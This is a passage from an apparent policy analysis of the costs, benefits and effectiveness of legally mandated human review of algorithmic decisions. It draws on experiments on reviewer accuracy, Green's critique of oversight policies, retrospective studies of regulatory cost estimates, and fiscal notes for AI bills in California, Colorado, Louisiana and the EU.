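Extra minutes help only if reviewers know what to look for. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers averaged 55 seconds per table, whether their answer was right or wrong. They caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted.

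Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy in the raw data. After the researchers accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower workers were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. A benefits reviewer would probably have similar trouble. A mistyped income is easy to see, but a reviewer who doesn't know an eligibility rule will struggle to notice that it was misapplied, however long they look.

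Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. They missed more of the AI's errors but also left more correct figures alone, so overall accuracy did not fall. The missed errors still matter if a law's purpose is to catch wrongful refusals. An agency that makes reviewers justify reversals but not agreements should expect fewer reversals. Iowa's health insurance law does the opposite by requiring a doctor to sign written reasons for each denial.

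Choosing the right reviewers may cost less than giving them more time. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence.

A heavy workload can make mistakes more serious without making them more common. Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure for half the images. Under pressure, the pathologists relied more on the AI. The 7% rate did not rise, but their wrong answers were further from the correct ones. An agency that monitored only the number of mistakes would miss this effect.

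The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and algorithms comes from child protection. In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills let social workers in one US county see an algorithm's score for some families but not others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted a child's risk of being placed in foster care. Teams of about five people decided which families to investigate. They also had details of the latest report about the child, which the algorithm did not use. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, even though the teams investigated no more families overall.

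Almost all the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, including those that a team discussed for at least 15 minutes. A 15-minute discussion among five people takes 75 minutes of paid time, five times what the imaginary benefits agency allows for each refusal. This doesn't prove that longer discussions caused the improvement, since harder cases take longer to discuss.

The trial is also limited as evidence for human review because it compared people who had an algorithm with people who didn't, while a review law adds people to an algorithm. For legal reasons, Grimon and Mills could only simulate what the algorithm would have done alone. The teams did better than the simulation that most favoured the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

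### Green's critique and the replies

Weak review may be worse than no review if it persuades people that a bad system is safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after examining 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. He concludes from the research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Yet the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

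Green also argues that review shifts blame to junior staff. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the people using it. The police chief said the technology hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green says an agency that trusts a system only if staff often overrule it should improve the system or stop using it.

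Green accepts that better design would probably make reviewers somewhat more effective, for instance if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the system's answer. That would be expensive, because making a fresh decision on a claim can take more than twice as long as checking the system's answer.

He doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. The child protection trial partly answers this objection, because the social workers could add to a good prediction using information the algorithm lacked. A benefits reviewer who can phone the claimant can also get such information, unlike one who sees only the system's score.

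Green proposes institutional review. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in a written report and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the report won approval. Walter (2023) similarly proposes, for the EU AI Act, testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

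Testing has a cost advantage for systems that make many decisions. A $100,000 test would add $10 per decision for a system that made 10,000 decisions and 10 cents for one that made a million. The test would also measure how many errors reviewers catch in a given time, which cost estimates lack. But approving a system in advance doesn't help a claimant whom it later refuses by mistake, so agencies would still need a way to reopen individual cases.

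Green's strongest point is that even perfectly accurate reviewers can't justify a system the government shouldn't be using at all, and that their success would make the system harder to oppose. The evidence on reviewers' accuracy is more mixed than he suggests, particularly where they have time, relevant knowledge and information of their own.

### Finding the break-even point

The value of a review duty depends on what reviewers change:

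net benefit = (errors caught × harm avoided per error) − (correct decisions wrongly reversed × harm per reversal) − harm from delay − cost of review

If an analyst has no figure for the harm avoided, they can calculate the break-even harm per error, which is how large the harm would have to be for the net benefit to equal zero.

Suppose that 3,000 of the imaginary agency's 60,000 refusals are wrong. When a reviewer reverses a correct refusal, the public pays $500 in benefits to someone who isn't entitled to them. Waiting for a reviewer costs each claimant $1. The table compares three ways of reviewing every refusal. The share of errors caught is invented for the first and third, while the second uses the 31% that Beck and colleagues found for errors of understanding.

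| | Careful review | Review by staff who don't know the rules well | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per refusal | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Cost of review | $750,000 | $750,000 | $200,000 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 1,800 (60%) | 930 (31%) | 150 (5%) |
| Correct refusals reversed | 570 (1%) | 570 (1%) | 114 (0.2%) |
| Cost of those reversals | $285,000 | $285,000 | $57,000 |
| Cost of delay | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
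| Total cost | $1,095,000 | $1,095,000 | $317,000 |
| Break-even harm per error caught | $608 | $1,177 | $2,113 |

If a wrongful refusal typically costs someone $300 a month for three months, the harm is $900. Of the three, only the careful review is then worth its cost. The quick check has by far the smallest budget but costs the most per error corrected. A fiscal note that gave only the cost of review would make the quick check look like the best choice.

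The break-even harm also rises as a system improves. If only 600 refusals were wrong, the careful review would catch 360 of them, and each correction would have to prevent about $3,075 in harm for the review to break even. Reviewing every refusal can therefore be worthwhile when a system is new but not once it has improved, unless each error causes very large harm.

The formula is hard to apply to benefit payments because they are transfers. A wrongly refused claimant's loss is partly the taxpayer's gain, and a wrongful payment benefits the claimant at the taxpayer's expense. An economist might exclude these transfers and count only further consequences, such as debt or eviction, but must treat both kinds of error the same way. The formula also leaves out what an agency learns from reviews. One corrected refusal may reveal a software fault that affects thousands of other people.

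Weloosely estimated earlier that ending the review of every refusal would save $224 for each error left uncorrected. That figure is based on reviewers catching every error. If they caught 60%, the saving would be about $373 per error. A review duty is less valuable when reviewers miss errors, so the case for removing it is stronger.

### Benefits without a price

Official assessments rarely get as far as this calculation. In draft tables that gave the AI Act's costs in euros, the European Commission labelled the Act's reduction in risks to safety and rights "not quantifiable". It meant that the benefit was impossible to calculate, and gave the value of avoiding rights infringements as an example. It labelled greater trust in AI "not directly quantifiable", meaning that officials could estimate it with much more data or many assumptions.

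In California, Behnke and colleagues put numbers only on reduced cybercrime and wrote that the "vast majority" of the expected benefits could not be quantified. They said the economic gains would be "far more dramatic" if they could include the rest, but readers cannot check that claim.

When an assessment gives no figure for benefits, readers who add up its columns in effect count the benefits as zero. Every review requirement then looks like a net cost, and more effective reviews look worse because they cost more. At the imaginary agency, the careful review would show a net cost of $750,000 and the quick check $200,000, although the careful review corrects 12 times as many errors.

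Critics of regulation can then make a case from costs alone. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four AI language models to estimate what the state's AB 1018 would cost firms. Most of the estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, and he acknowledged that they were rough. He suggested that the bill might already be close to the point where the costs of mandatory human oversight outweigh its benefits, but he didn't estimate the benefits, which he would need to do to locate that point.

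Researchers can sometimes put a monetary value on part of the harm. Grimon and Mills estimated that the child protection algorithm had prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children. They calculated savings of $1.25 million, using an earlier estimate that each case costs the public at least $62,500 in special education, criminal justice and health care. That figure excludes the children's suffering. Building and running the tool for two years cost about $280,000. Some of the children may already have been victims, which would reduce the savings, but even a quarter of the amount would cover the cost of the tool.

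Governments have good reasons not to put a price on rights. If harm is measured as money lost, wrongly refusing a mortgage counts as far more harmful than wrongly refusing a food benefit, even if losing the benefit leaves a family hungry. A person may also be owed a hearing even when the original decision was correct. The formula assigns no benefit to a review that confirms a correct refusal, although someone has listened to the claimant's objection and explained the result. And a government that puts a price on a right may come to treat infringing it as acceptable whenever protecting it costs more than that price.

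An agency can't work out from those reasons how many reviewers to hire. A break-even figure can help it decide without putting a price on the right, because legislators still judge whether preventing an error is worth the amount. The European Commission could have published such a figure for the AI Act. If reviewers caught every error, the spot checks described earlier would find about 80 for €7,764, or €97 each. If reviewers caught only 31% of them, they would find about 25, at roughly €313 each.

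## How estimates have compared with later spending

Once a review duty has applied for a year or two, an analyst can compare the forecast cost with what organisations spent. Comparing the totals alone can mislead, because each total is the product of several numbers:

spending = organisations covered × cases per organisation × cost per case × share of required reviews carried out

Suppose a government expects 100 agencies to each review 1,000 refusals a year, at 15 minutes per review and $50 an hour. Like most official estimates, this forecast assumes full compliance. The table compares it with three possible outcomes.

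| | Forecast | More cases, shorter reviews | Longer reviews, half never done | Fewer agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies covered | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Cases per agency | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minutes per review | 15 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Share carried out | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Reviews completed | 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Spending | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $500,000 |

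In the first two outcomes, spending matches the forecast to the dollar even though two of the four forecast numbers were badly wrong, because the errors cancel. In the outcome with more cases and shorter reviews, the ratios of actual to forecast numbers are 1, 3, ⅓ and 1, which multiply to 1. Total spending therefore doesn't show that claimants got only a third of the expected review time.

In the last outcome, the forecast is two and a half times too high, even though the analyst correctly estimated the length and cost of a review. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly reduce the minutes per review in the next estimate.

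*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives a similar example from pollution control. A regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, but 200 plants spend $100,000 each, so the total is $20 million either way. The plants are also cleaner to begin with than the regulator thought, so each unit of pollution removed costs $4,000 instead of about $2,667. The estimate is too high per plant, too low per unit of pollution, and right in total. For human review, the closest equivalent to a unit of pollution removed is a wrong decision corrected, which few official estimates count.

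The figure for later spending is also partly an estimate. An agency's accounts may show $750,000 in reviewers' wages, but analysts have to guess how much of that the agency would have spent without the law.

### Retrospective studies of regulation

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of cost estimates comes from US rules on pollution and workplace safety. Harrington and colleagues at the research institute Resources for the Future found 25 rules with both a regulator's forecast and a reasonably detailed later study. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or fell within its stated range.

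| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure reduced | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

(The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but its table and text give two.)

The unit cost estimates from the two US federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, showed no consistent bias. They were too high for six rules, too low for six and accurate for seven. The agencies' estimates of total cost were still more often too high than too low, largely because the rules reduced pollution or exposure less than the agencies had expected. State and foreign regulators overestimated unit costs in six of seven cases.

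The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), expanded the sample to 28 rules. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises its results for total cost as 15 overestimates, three underestimates and 11 accurate forecasts. These add up to 29, not 28, so at least one of the counts must be wrong, but overestimates still outnumber underestimates.

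The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a larger review, found a weaker pattern across 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. Cost estimates were too high for 16 rules, too low for 12 and accurate for 12. The other seven had no later figure for comparison. The excess of overestimates came from a single study of energy standards for household appliances. Without that study's six rules, there were 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates.

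The errors in benefits were much more one-sided, with 19 overestimates and two underestimates. The budget office thought this fitted the theory that organisations produce information favourable to their own actions. So if review costs turn out lower than forecast, the benefits may too, particularly if the money is saved by not doing the reviews.

The two teams also disagreed about what counts as an overestimate. In the 1970s, a US rule required firms to protect workers at coke ovens. Firms spent far less than regulators had forecast, mainly because many didn't fully comply. Under Harrington and colleagues' definition, a forecast is an overestimate of total cost when poor compliance keeps spending below it. The Office of Management and Budget classed the same forecast as an underestimate, because the engineering controls in the rule had proved infeasible and their true cost was higher than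 regulators thought.

Human review could easily produce the same disagreement. If a proper review takes an hour instead of the 15 minutes in the budget, an overstretched agency might review only one in ten of the cases it budgeted for. Its spending would be 40% of the forecast, and a legislator could conclude that the duty was cheaper than expected, even though each review cost four times the estimate.

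The most thorough recent review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers how firms complied as well as what they paid. It examines 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had predicted. Few of the studies provided evidence on a rule's total cost. The journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023), groups the evidence under compliance strategies, prices, unit costs and total costs.

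Firms can respond to a review law in several ways. An insurer could hire reviewers, let its software approve claims but never refuse them, or stop using the software. It could also give an employee formal responsibility for every decision and argue that the law no longer applies. Hiring reviewers adds wages, while limiting the software to approvals gives up some of the savings from automation. An estimate based only on reviewers' time would be wrong for every option except hiring reviewers, however carefully that time was measured.

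Samples from outside the United States are smaller. Simpson reports that regulators overestimated costs for five of eight British rules, and by a factor of two or more for four of five EU environmental rules. Forecasts for eight Dutch environmental rules were unusually accurate. They totaled about €12 billion, which was only 13% too high. The researchers who reported this credited the country's relatively good statistics.

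Who makes the forecast also matters. Simpson describes a study by Hodges that focused on industry forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 cost forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. This is a reason to be cautious about business groups' cost estimates for AI laws, but it doesn't show that a regulator's lower estimate is right.

### Why estimates are often too high

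The usual explanation for overestimates is innovation. When the US limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, analysts expected the cleaning equipment to remove 80% to 85% of the gas, but it typically removed about 95%. They also expected older boilers to handle only 5% low-sulphur coal in their fuel mix, but engineers found that some could take 40%. Economic incentives such as tradable permits reward firms for finding cheaper methods, and Harrington and colleagues found that regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules in their sample that used such incentives.

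Human review offers fewer opportunities of this kind, because most of its cost is the time reviewers spend thinking about cases. Software could shorten a review without weakening it by collecting a claimant's documents in one place. Summarising the system's reasons for a refusal might also save time, but partly by making it easier for the reviewer to agree. Analysts who allow for falling costs need to know whether the savings they expect would weaken the review.

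Part of the overestimate can arise before a rule takes effect, because legislators and regulators often soften a proposal after its cost has been estimated and don't always update the published figure. California did update its estimate when it narrowed its rules on automated decisions. German ministries estimate costs from the draft that the cabinet approves, and nobody routinely updates the estimate when parliament amends the bill, according to *Bürokratiekosten senken* (2025), a report by the Sachverständigenrat, Germany's council of economic experts. A 2024 law to cut paperwork was an exception. After parliament dropped a plan for reading passports digitally at airports, a new estimate reduced the promised yearly saving of €310.7 million by €31.5 million.

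Regulators also have reasons to choose high figures. A cautious estimate is easier to defend in court. According to Fraas and colleagues, firms complain loudly when an official estimate is far too low, but nobody has as strong a motive to point out one that is far too high. Some estimates are intended as maximums, as the European Commission said of its figures for the AI Act.

Other errors make estimates too low. The most common is leaving out some of those who bear the costs. Germany's supply-chain law requires large firms to check for human rights and environmental problems among their suppliers. The official estimate of its paperwork cost is €15.1 million a year, or about €3,150 for each of roughly 4,800 firms. But the firms get much of their information by questioning their suppliers, and the estimate excludes the suppliers' time. If each firm questioned 100 suppliers and each reply took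 an hour at €40, the suppliers' time would cost €19.2 million, more than the entire official estimate. The Sachverständigenrat concluded that the official figure could be far too low.

The AI Act's estimates have a similar weakness where one provider has many deployers.

Governments are also known for underestimating the cost of their own projects. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail systems in eight US cities, where local officials underestimated construction and running costs and greatly overestimated passenger numbers. Harrington and colleagues suggest that a public agency and its contractors both want a project to grow and have little interest in publicising its rising cost, whereas firms facing a regulation usually want less of it and complain.

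A state agency that must review its own AI decisions doesn't fit either pattern well. It may request more money than it needs if it dislikes the bill, or say little about the cost if it is eager to buy the software. The record of pollution rules is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimates in fiscal notes for such agencies will be too high or too low.

### What the samples leave uncertain

Researchers study the rules for which they can find data. The 47 rules in the budget office's review were less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period, and the office called them a convenience sample. Fraas and colleagues found that studies of power plants dominate the later research, because government agencies collect detailed data on individual boilers. There is no comparable public record of the work done at each desk in a benefits office.

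The budget office's 47 rules include 15 of the 28 in Harrington and colleagues' journal article, so the two reviews aren't independent. Simpson tried to compare forecasts with later costs across all the earlier reviews but found only 18 usable pairs of figures.

He also showed that a list with many overestimates doesn't prove bias. Suppose officials forecast that a review duty will cost each of five agencies $100,000. Four of the agencies get few requests for review and spend $70,000 each. The fifth spends $220,000 because a software fault produces many wrong refusals. The forecast was too high for 80% of the agencies, but the forecast total of $500,000 matched what they spent.

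Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost is misleading in a different way. For these five agencies, the ratio is 1.43 four times and 0.45 once. The average is 1.23, so the forecasts seem to be 23% too high even though they contain no overall error. The average is skewed upward because an unexpectedly low cost can raise the ratio without limit, while an unexpectedly high one can only lower it towards zero.

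Simpson instead tested whether forecasts and later costs fell along the line expected if the forecasts were right on average. With 18 pairs, he couldn't rule out that they did, but a sample that small could easily miss a real bias. Simpson also worked for the EPA, which had produced some of the estimates that others criticised. His more useful finding is that individual forecasts were often far too high or far too low, which a government can't fix by reducing every estimate by a standard percentage.

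A large error in an estimate may not change the decision if the expected benefits far exceed the costs, but it can in a closer case. The budget office points to the US rule on airbags, where regulators had overstated the number of lives saved by a factor of three or more. Researchers who corrected for this still found airbags a relatively good investment. At the imaginary benefits agency, careful review of every refusal would break even if each error caught was worth $608. If the reviews took 50% longer than planned, that figure would rise to $817, still below the $900 that a typical wrongful refusal cost the claimant.

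### Privacy and platform laws

The GDPR is the most obvious digital comparison, partly because it gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. When the European Commission proposed the regulation in 2012, it forecast that replacing many national laws with one would save firms about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs.

Some of that saving depended on firms having only one set of rules to follow. The Sachverständigenrat reports that firms active in several EU countries must still follow national data protection laws, because the GDPR lets member states depart from some of its rules. It adds that authorities may interpret the same rule differently even within Germany. This weakens the main assumption behind the saving, but firms may still have saved something.

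Economists have mostly measured other effects of the GDPR. Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms cut their data storage by 26%, and the researchers calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data. They inferred the 20% figure from firms' behaviour, so it can't be subtracted from a forecast of €2.3 billion in paperwork savings. It also covers all the law's duties, and staff time spent reconsidering automated decisions is probably a very small part of it.

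The best-known forecast for California's privacy law is the state's 2019 assessment, which put firms' initial compliance costs at $55 billion. It assumed as many as 570,000 firms would have to comply, at an average of about $96,000 each. When the consultancy that wrote it assessed the state's automated-decision rules in 2024, it counted only 52,326 firms subject to the privacy law.

At the earlier average cost, 52,326 firms would spend about $5 billion, though this is a rough figure because the remaining firms are larger than average and would each spend more. Some of the drop also comes from a change in the law, since voters raised one of its thresholds from 50,000 consumers or households to 100,000. The newer count is also an estimate, not a record of who complied or what they paid. Still, it suggests that the number of firms was the weakest part of the $55 billion estimate, and that a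 better estimate of the cost per firm would have done little to correct the total.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a requirement for human review. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user can complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone; qualified staff must supervise the decision. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and the median time they took to decide. The largest platforms must also report how many people work on content moderation, including complaints.

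With these figures, an outsider can at least check whether a staffing claim is plausible. If a platform received a million complaints a year and reviewers spent one minute on each, it would need about ten full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. At five minutes each, it would need 52. If a platform reported 20 reviewers, they could average no more than about two minutes per complaint, even if they did nothing else.

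The calculation gives an upper limit, because the same employees may also handle first decisions, training and legal questions. The published median measures waiting time, as do the response times of US health insurers, so it can't be used to exclude this other work.

An analyst testing the Commission's original forecast for the Digital Services Act would need the platforms' complaint numbers and the handling time per complaint. Large platforms had appeal systems before the law, so the analyst would have to subtract the appeals that platforms were already hearing, and current staffing doesn't measure what the law added.

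### Spending under AI laws

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the few AI laws old enough for cost estimates to be compared with later spending. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law doesn't require a person to review individual decisions, so its costs can't be used to estimate the cost of human review, but it shows how much the compliance rate can affect spending.

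Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. If each audit cost a hypothetical $20,000, the 18 employers with audits would have spent $360,000. An estimate that assumed all 391 employers complied would come to $7.8 million, about 22 times too high, even if it used the correct price per audit.

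The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that their managers keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. The error could therefore be in the formula's figure for the number of organisations covered or in its figure for the share that complied, and the published audits don't show which.

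Early evidence for the EU AI Act consists of expectations. *EU AI Act*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a survey of more than 100 AI startups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. The survey suggested that at least 33% of AI systems could count as high-risk, more than twice the top of the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. About half of the startups expected compliance to cost between €160,000 and €330,000, and 19% expected it to cost more. Sixteen percent would consider stopping AI development.

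These answers are only a weak test of the Commission's assumptions. The startups were predicting how a complicated law would classify their own products, and founders who worried about the law may have been more willing to take part. The startups' cost range also seems to include a quality management system, and it is close to Renda and colleagues' one-off estimate for setting one up. If the startups took their figures from the public debate about that estimate, the similarity does not independently confirm it.

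The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* presents modelled compliance costs for a small or medium-sized AI provider, which can be mistaken for survey results when quoted alone. The calculations, by the firm Intellera Consulting, put the cost at €301,200 in one scenario and about €4 million in another, which treats the cost as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market. Using EU innovation hubs and testing facilities would reduce the lower figure to €229,444. The calculations include no spending reported by such providers, so the thirteenfold gap comes entirely from the choice of method. It supports the earlier objection to estimating compliance costs as a percentage of what software is worth.

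Vendors' price lists give the asking price, before discounts, for a package such as an audit or a documentation tool. They leave out the time the customer's own employees spend. They can help an analyst estimate the cost of an audit, but they are of little use for human review, which organisations mostly do with their own staff.

Many small firms had probably spent very little on the Act by mid-2025. KVK, the Dutch chamber of commerce, surveyed 651 entrepreneurs that June, and its *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports that they were still largely unfamiliar with the law. Low spending at that stage would not show whether the €7,764 estimated for human oversight was too high, because the duties for high-risk systems had not begun.

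Nobody has yet had to comply with the requirements discussed above or with the review duties in California, Colorado and Iowa, so there are no figures for actual spending on human review under any of these laws. Some forecasts will never be tested. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, so its widely varying estimates can't be compared with later spending. California's original estimate of $835 million covered rules that the state then narrowed.

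### Recording reviewers' time

Older review duties, including those under the GDPR, could provide better evidence if organisations recorded how much time their staff spent on reviews, but their ordinary systems aren't designed for this. Payroll software records a caseworker's total hours without separating time spent on new claims from time spent on reviews. Case software usually records when a request arrived and when someone closed it, but not how long anyone worked on it. Even a log of when a reviewer opened a file can mislead, because the reviewer may leave the file open over lunch or read the important documents in another program.

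Agencies also have little reason to check their forecasts against experience. The Office of Management and Budget noted in 2005 that no general rule required US federal agencies to do so. Harrington and colleagues add that such studies use up an agency's resources and may produce embarrassing results. For human review, the results could also create legal problems. If an agency records that its reviews take 40 seconds on average, people could use that figure as evidence that the reviews aren't meaningful. The 1.2-second review time reported for Cigna's doctors caused the company far more trouble than having no figure would have.

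German ministries are supposed to evaluate laws that cost more than €5 million a year. A human review requirement officially estimated to cost €4 million a year would fall below that threshold, even if the estimate was low only because it left out the cost of the reviewers. In 2019, senior officials decided to publish the evaluations on a central platform. According to the Sachverständigenrat, the platform still didn't exist in 2025, and ministries had finished some evaluations late.

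Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later study, including what to measure and which data to collect, when the government adopts the rule. According to the Sachverständigenrat, Norwegian guidance also tells officials to document the situation before a law takes effect if they can. For a review duty, that would mean recording how many decisions staff already check and how long the checks take.

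The Sachverständigenrat warns that collecting data can create paperwork, but an agency wouldn't have to time every review. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency timed a random 400 of its 60,000 yearly reviews and found an average of 15 minutes, with a standard deviation also of 15 minutes. The true average would probably be within about 1.5 minutes of that figure, and the true yearly cost within about $75,000 of the $750,000 estimate. If noting the time took a minute per case, timing all 400 would take less than seven hours of staff time and cost about $330.

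The sample would have to include the long and complicated cases. The agency should also record whether the reviewer changed the decision and how senior the reviewer was, so that it could compare the cost of a review with what the review achieved. Staff may work more slowly or more quickly when they know they are being timed, and if the agency used the results to set targets, reviewers would soon adjust their pace to match them.

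## How cost figures affect the strength of review requirements

Legislators vote on a review requirement years before anyone can compare its estimated cost with what organisations spend, so an inaccurate estimate can weaken a law as easily as an accurate one. A high estimate can send a bill to an extra committee, lead its sponsor to redraft it, or give its opponents a figure to publicise. California's recent bills on automated decisions include examples of each, although other factors often explain what happened at least as well.

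### Committee thresholds

In Louisiana, a bill that would cost the state enough money must pass a spending committee as well as the committee that handles its subject. The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Requirements for Employers with ADS on Employee Decisions* (2026), the fiscal note on House Bill 638, lists the thresholds: $100,000 a year in public costs for the Senate, and $100,000 from the state's general fund for the House.

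The state labour agency requested $2.6 million to enforce HB 638, which is far above both thresholds. Even one investigator costs about $124,000 a year with benefits, so a bill can avoid the second committee only if the state hires almost nobody to enforce it.

When an estimate is near the threshold, a small revision can move it to the other side. The two estimates for Colorado's 2026 act, $120,596 and then $56,286, would have fallen on opposite sides of Louisiana's threshold.

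In California, each chamber's appropriations committee can place bills with significant state costs on a suspense file, then take them up together at a later hearing and pass, amend or hold each one. A held bill normally goes no further. SB 1248, which would have required state employees to review a system's suggested refusals of benefits and licences, won its first two committee votes 13–0 and 9–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248*. The Senate's appropriations committee put it on the suspense file on 4 May 2026 and held it ten days later, for reasons not recorded in the published history.

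Both procedures count only public money, so they make it harder to require review of government decisions than of private ones, even though a person whom a benefits office wrongly refuses can't go to a competitor.

### Drafting changes that lower an estimate

A bill's sponsor who needs a lower cost estimate can reduce the number of decisions or organisations the bill covers, or the public money it provides. Each change removes protection from some people, and the estimate doesn't identify them.

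The imaginary benefits agency saves $637,500 a year by reviewing refusals only on request instead of reviewing every one, if 5% of refused claimants ask. The other 57,000 claimants get no review. Some of them know the refusal was right, but others didn't understand the notice or were too ill to reply.

A bill can also limit its duties to decisions that go against someone. The sponsor of California's AB 1018, which covered automated decisions in fields such as jobs, housing and credit, narrowed the bill this way in August 2026. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), a refusal is an adverse outcome, but a worse price counts only if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to the service. A borrower who is charged a slightly higher rate because of an error in her file might have no right to an explanation or an appeal.

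Limiting the review requirement to decisions made solely by the system is probably the most damaging change. Supporters of a later California bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those let it make final decisions with no human input. On those figures, a law limited to fully automated decisions would miss four-fifths of the managers who use AI this way. If the same share applied at the benefits agency, the cost of reviewing refusals would fall from $750,000 to $150,000. The agency could lower it further by having an employee click "approve" on the remaining automated refusals, though the experiments on automation bias suggest that this approval might be of little value.

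Exempting small firms is easier to justify, because they spread the fixed costs of software and training over fewer decisions. But they employ many people, and a worker wrongly dismissed by software loses as much at a small firm as at a large one. In CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition of business groups asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 employees or fewer. Even a threshold of 50 would leave out 41% of California's employees, about 7.5 million people, based on figures in a study that CalChamber's affiliate commissioned.

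Giving agencies no new money lowers the cost estimate but leaves the legal duty unchanged. For SB 7, a 2025 bill on automated decisions about workers, California's Labor Commissioner asked for at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. According to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), the office would need more if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints a year. The committee's staff thought a few dozen was probably too low in a state with nearly 17 million wage earners. Without new money, some of these complaints, or others about unpaid wages, would have to wait.

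### The $1 billion estimate for SB 7

SB 7 began as a broad bill. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems, let them see and correct their data, and give them an appeal to a human reviewer. In June 2025 CalChamber announced that it could cost businesses more than $1 billion a year. The figure comes from Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025), a study of 29 May for a foundation affiliated with CalChamber. Encina gives a range of $524 million to $1.05 billion, which breaks down as follows:

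| Type of request | Requests a year | Hours each | Annual cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See or correct data (2% of workers) | 215,000 | 12–24 | $313–627 million | 60% |
| Appeal over a promotion (5%) | 169,000 | 6–12 | $123–247 million | 24% |
| Appeal over a bonus (5%) | 119,000 | 6–12 | $87–174 million | 17% |

Most of the cost is for handling data requests, in which nobody reviews a decision. Human review accounts for $210 million to $421 million. CalChamber, however, told the public that the costs came from the provisions on promotions and bonuses.

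Encina deserves some credit for publishing a request rate, a time per case and a wage, which most official estimates leave out. Publishing these figures also makes the weaknesses in its estimate easy to find.

The oddest part of the estimate is that it bases promotion appeals on the number of people who were promoted. Encina took a survey in which 31.5% of people had received a promotion in the past year, applied that rate to the 10.7 million Californians in firms with at least 50 employees, and assumed that 5% of the result would appeal. But the people who might want to appeal are those who didn't get a promotion, and the study has no count of them, so the true number of appeals could be higher or lower.

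Encina also assumes that software helped decide every promotion and bonus it counts. It prices every hour at the pay of a human resources manager, $242,965 a year with benefits, although a less senior employee could gather most of the documents. The legislature's staff used about $150,000 for a similar post. At that rate, the appeals would cost $130 million to $260 million. If software helped make 60% of the decisions, the range would fall to $78 million to $156 million.

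The hour estimates are not based on measurements. Six hours is plausible for a disputed promotion, which involves a manager's reasons and a personnel file, but it is eight times what the benefits agency allows for a contested refusal. For data requests, Encina cites an average cost of $1,524 from a Gartner study. Its own assumptions give $1,458 to $2,916, so the low end is close to Gartner's average and the high end is almost double it. Encina also subtracted nothing for access rights that already exist under California's privacy law.

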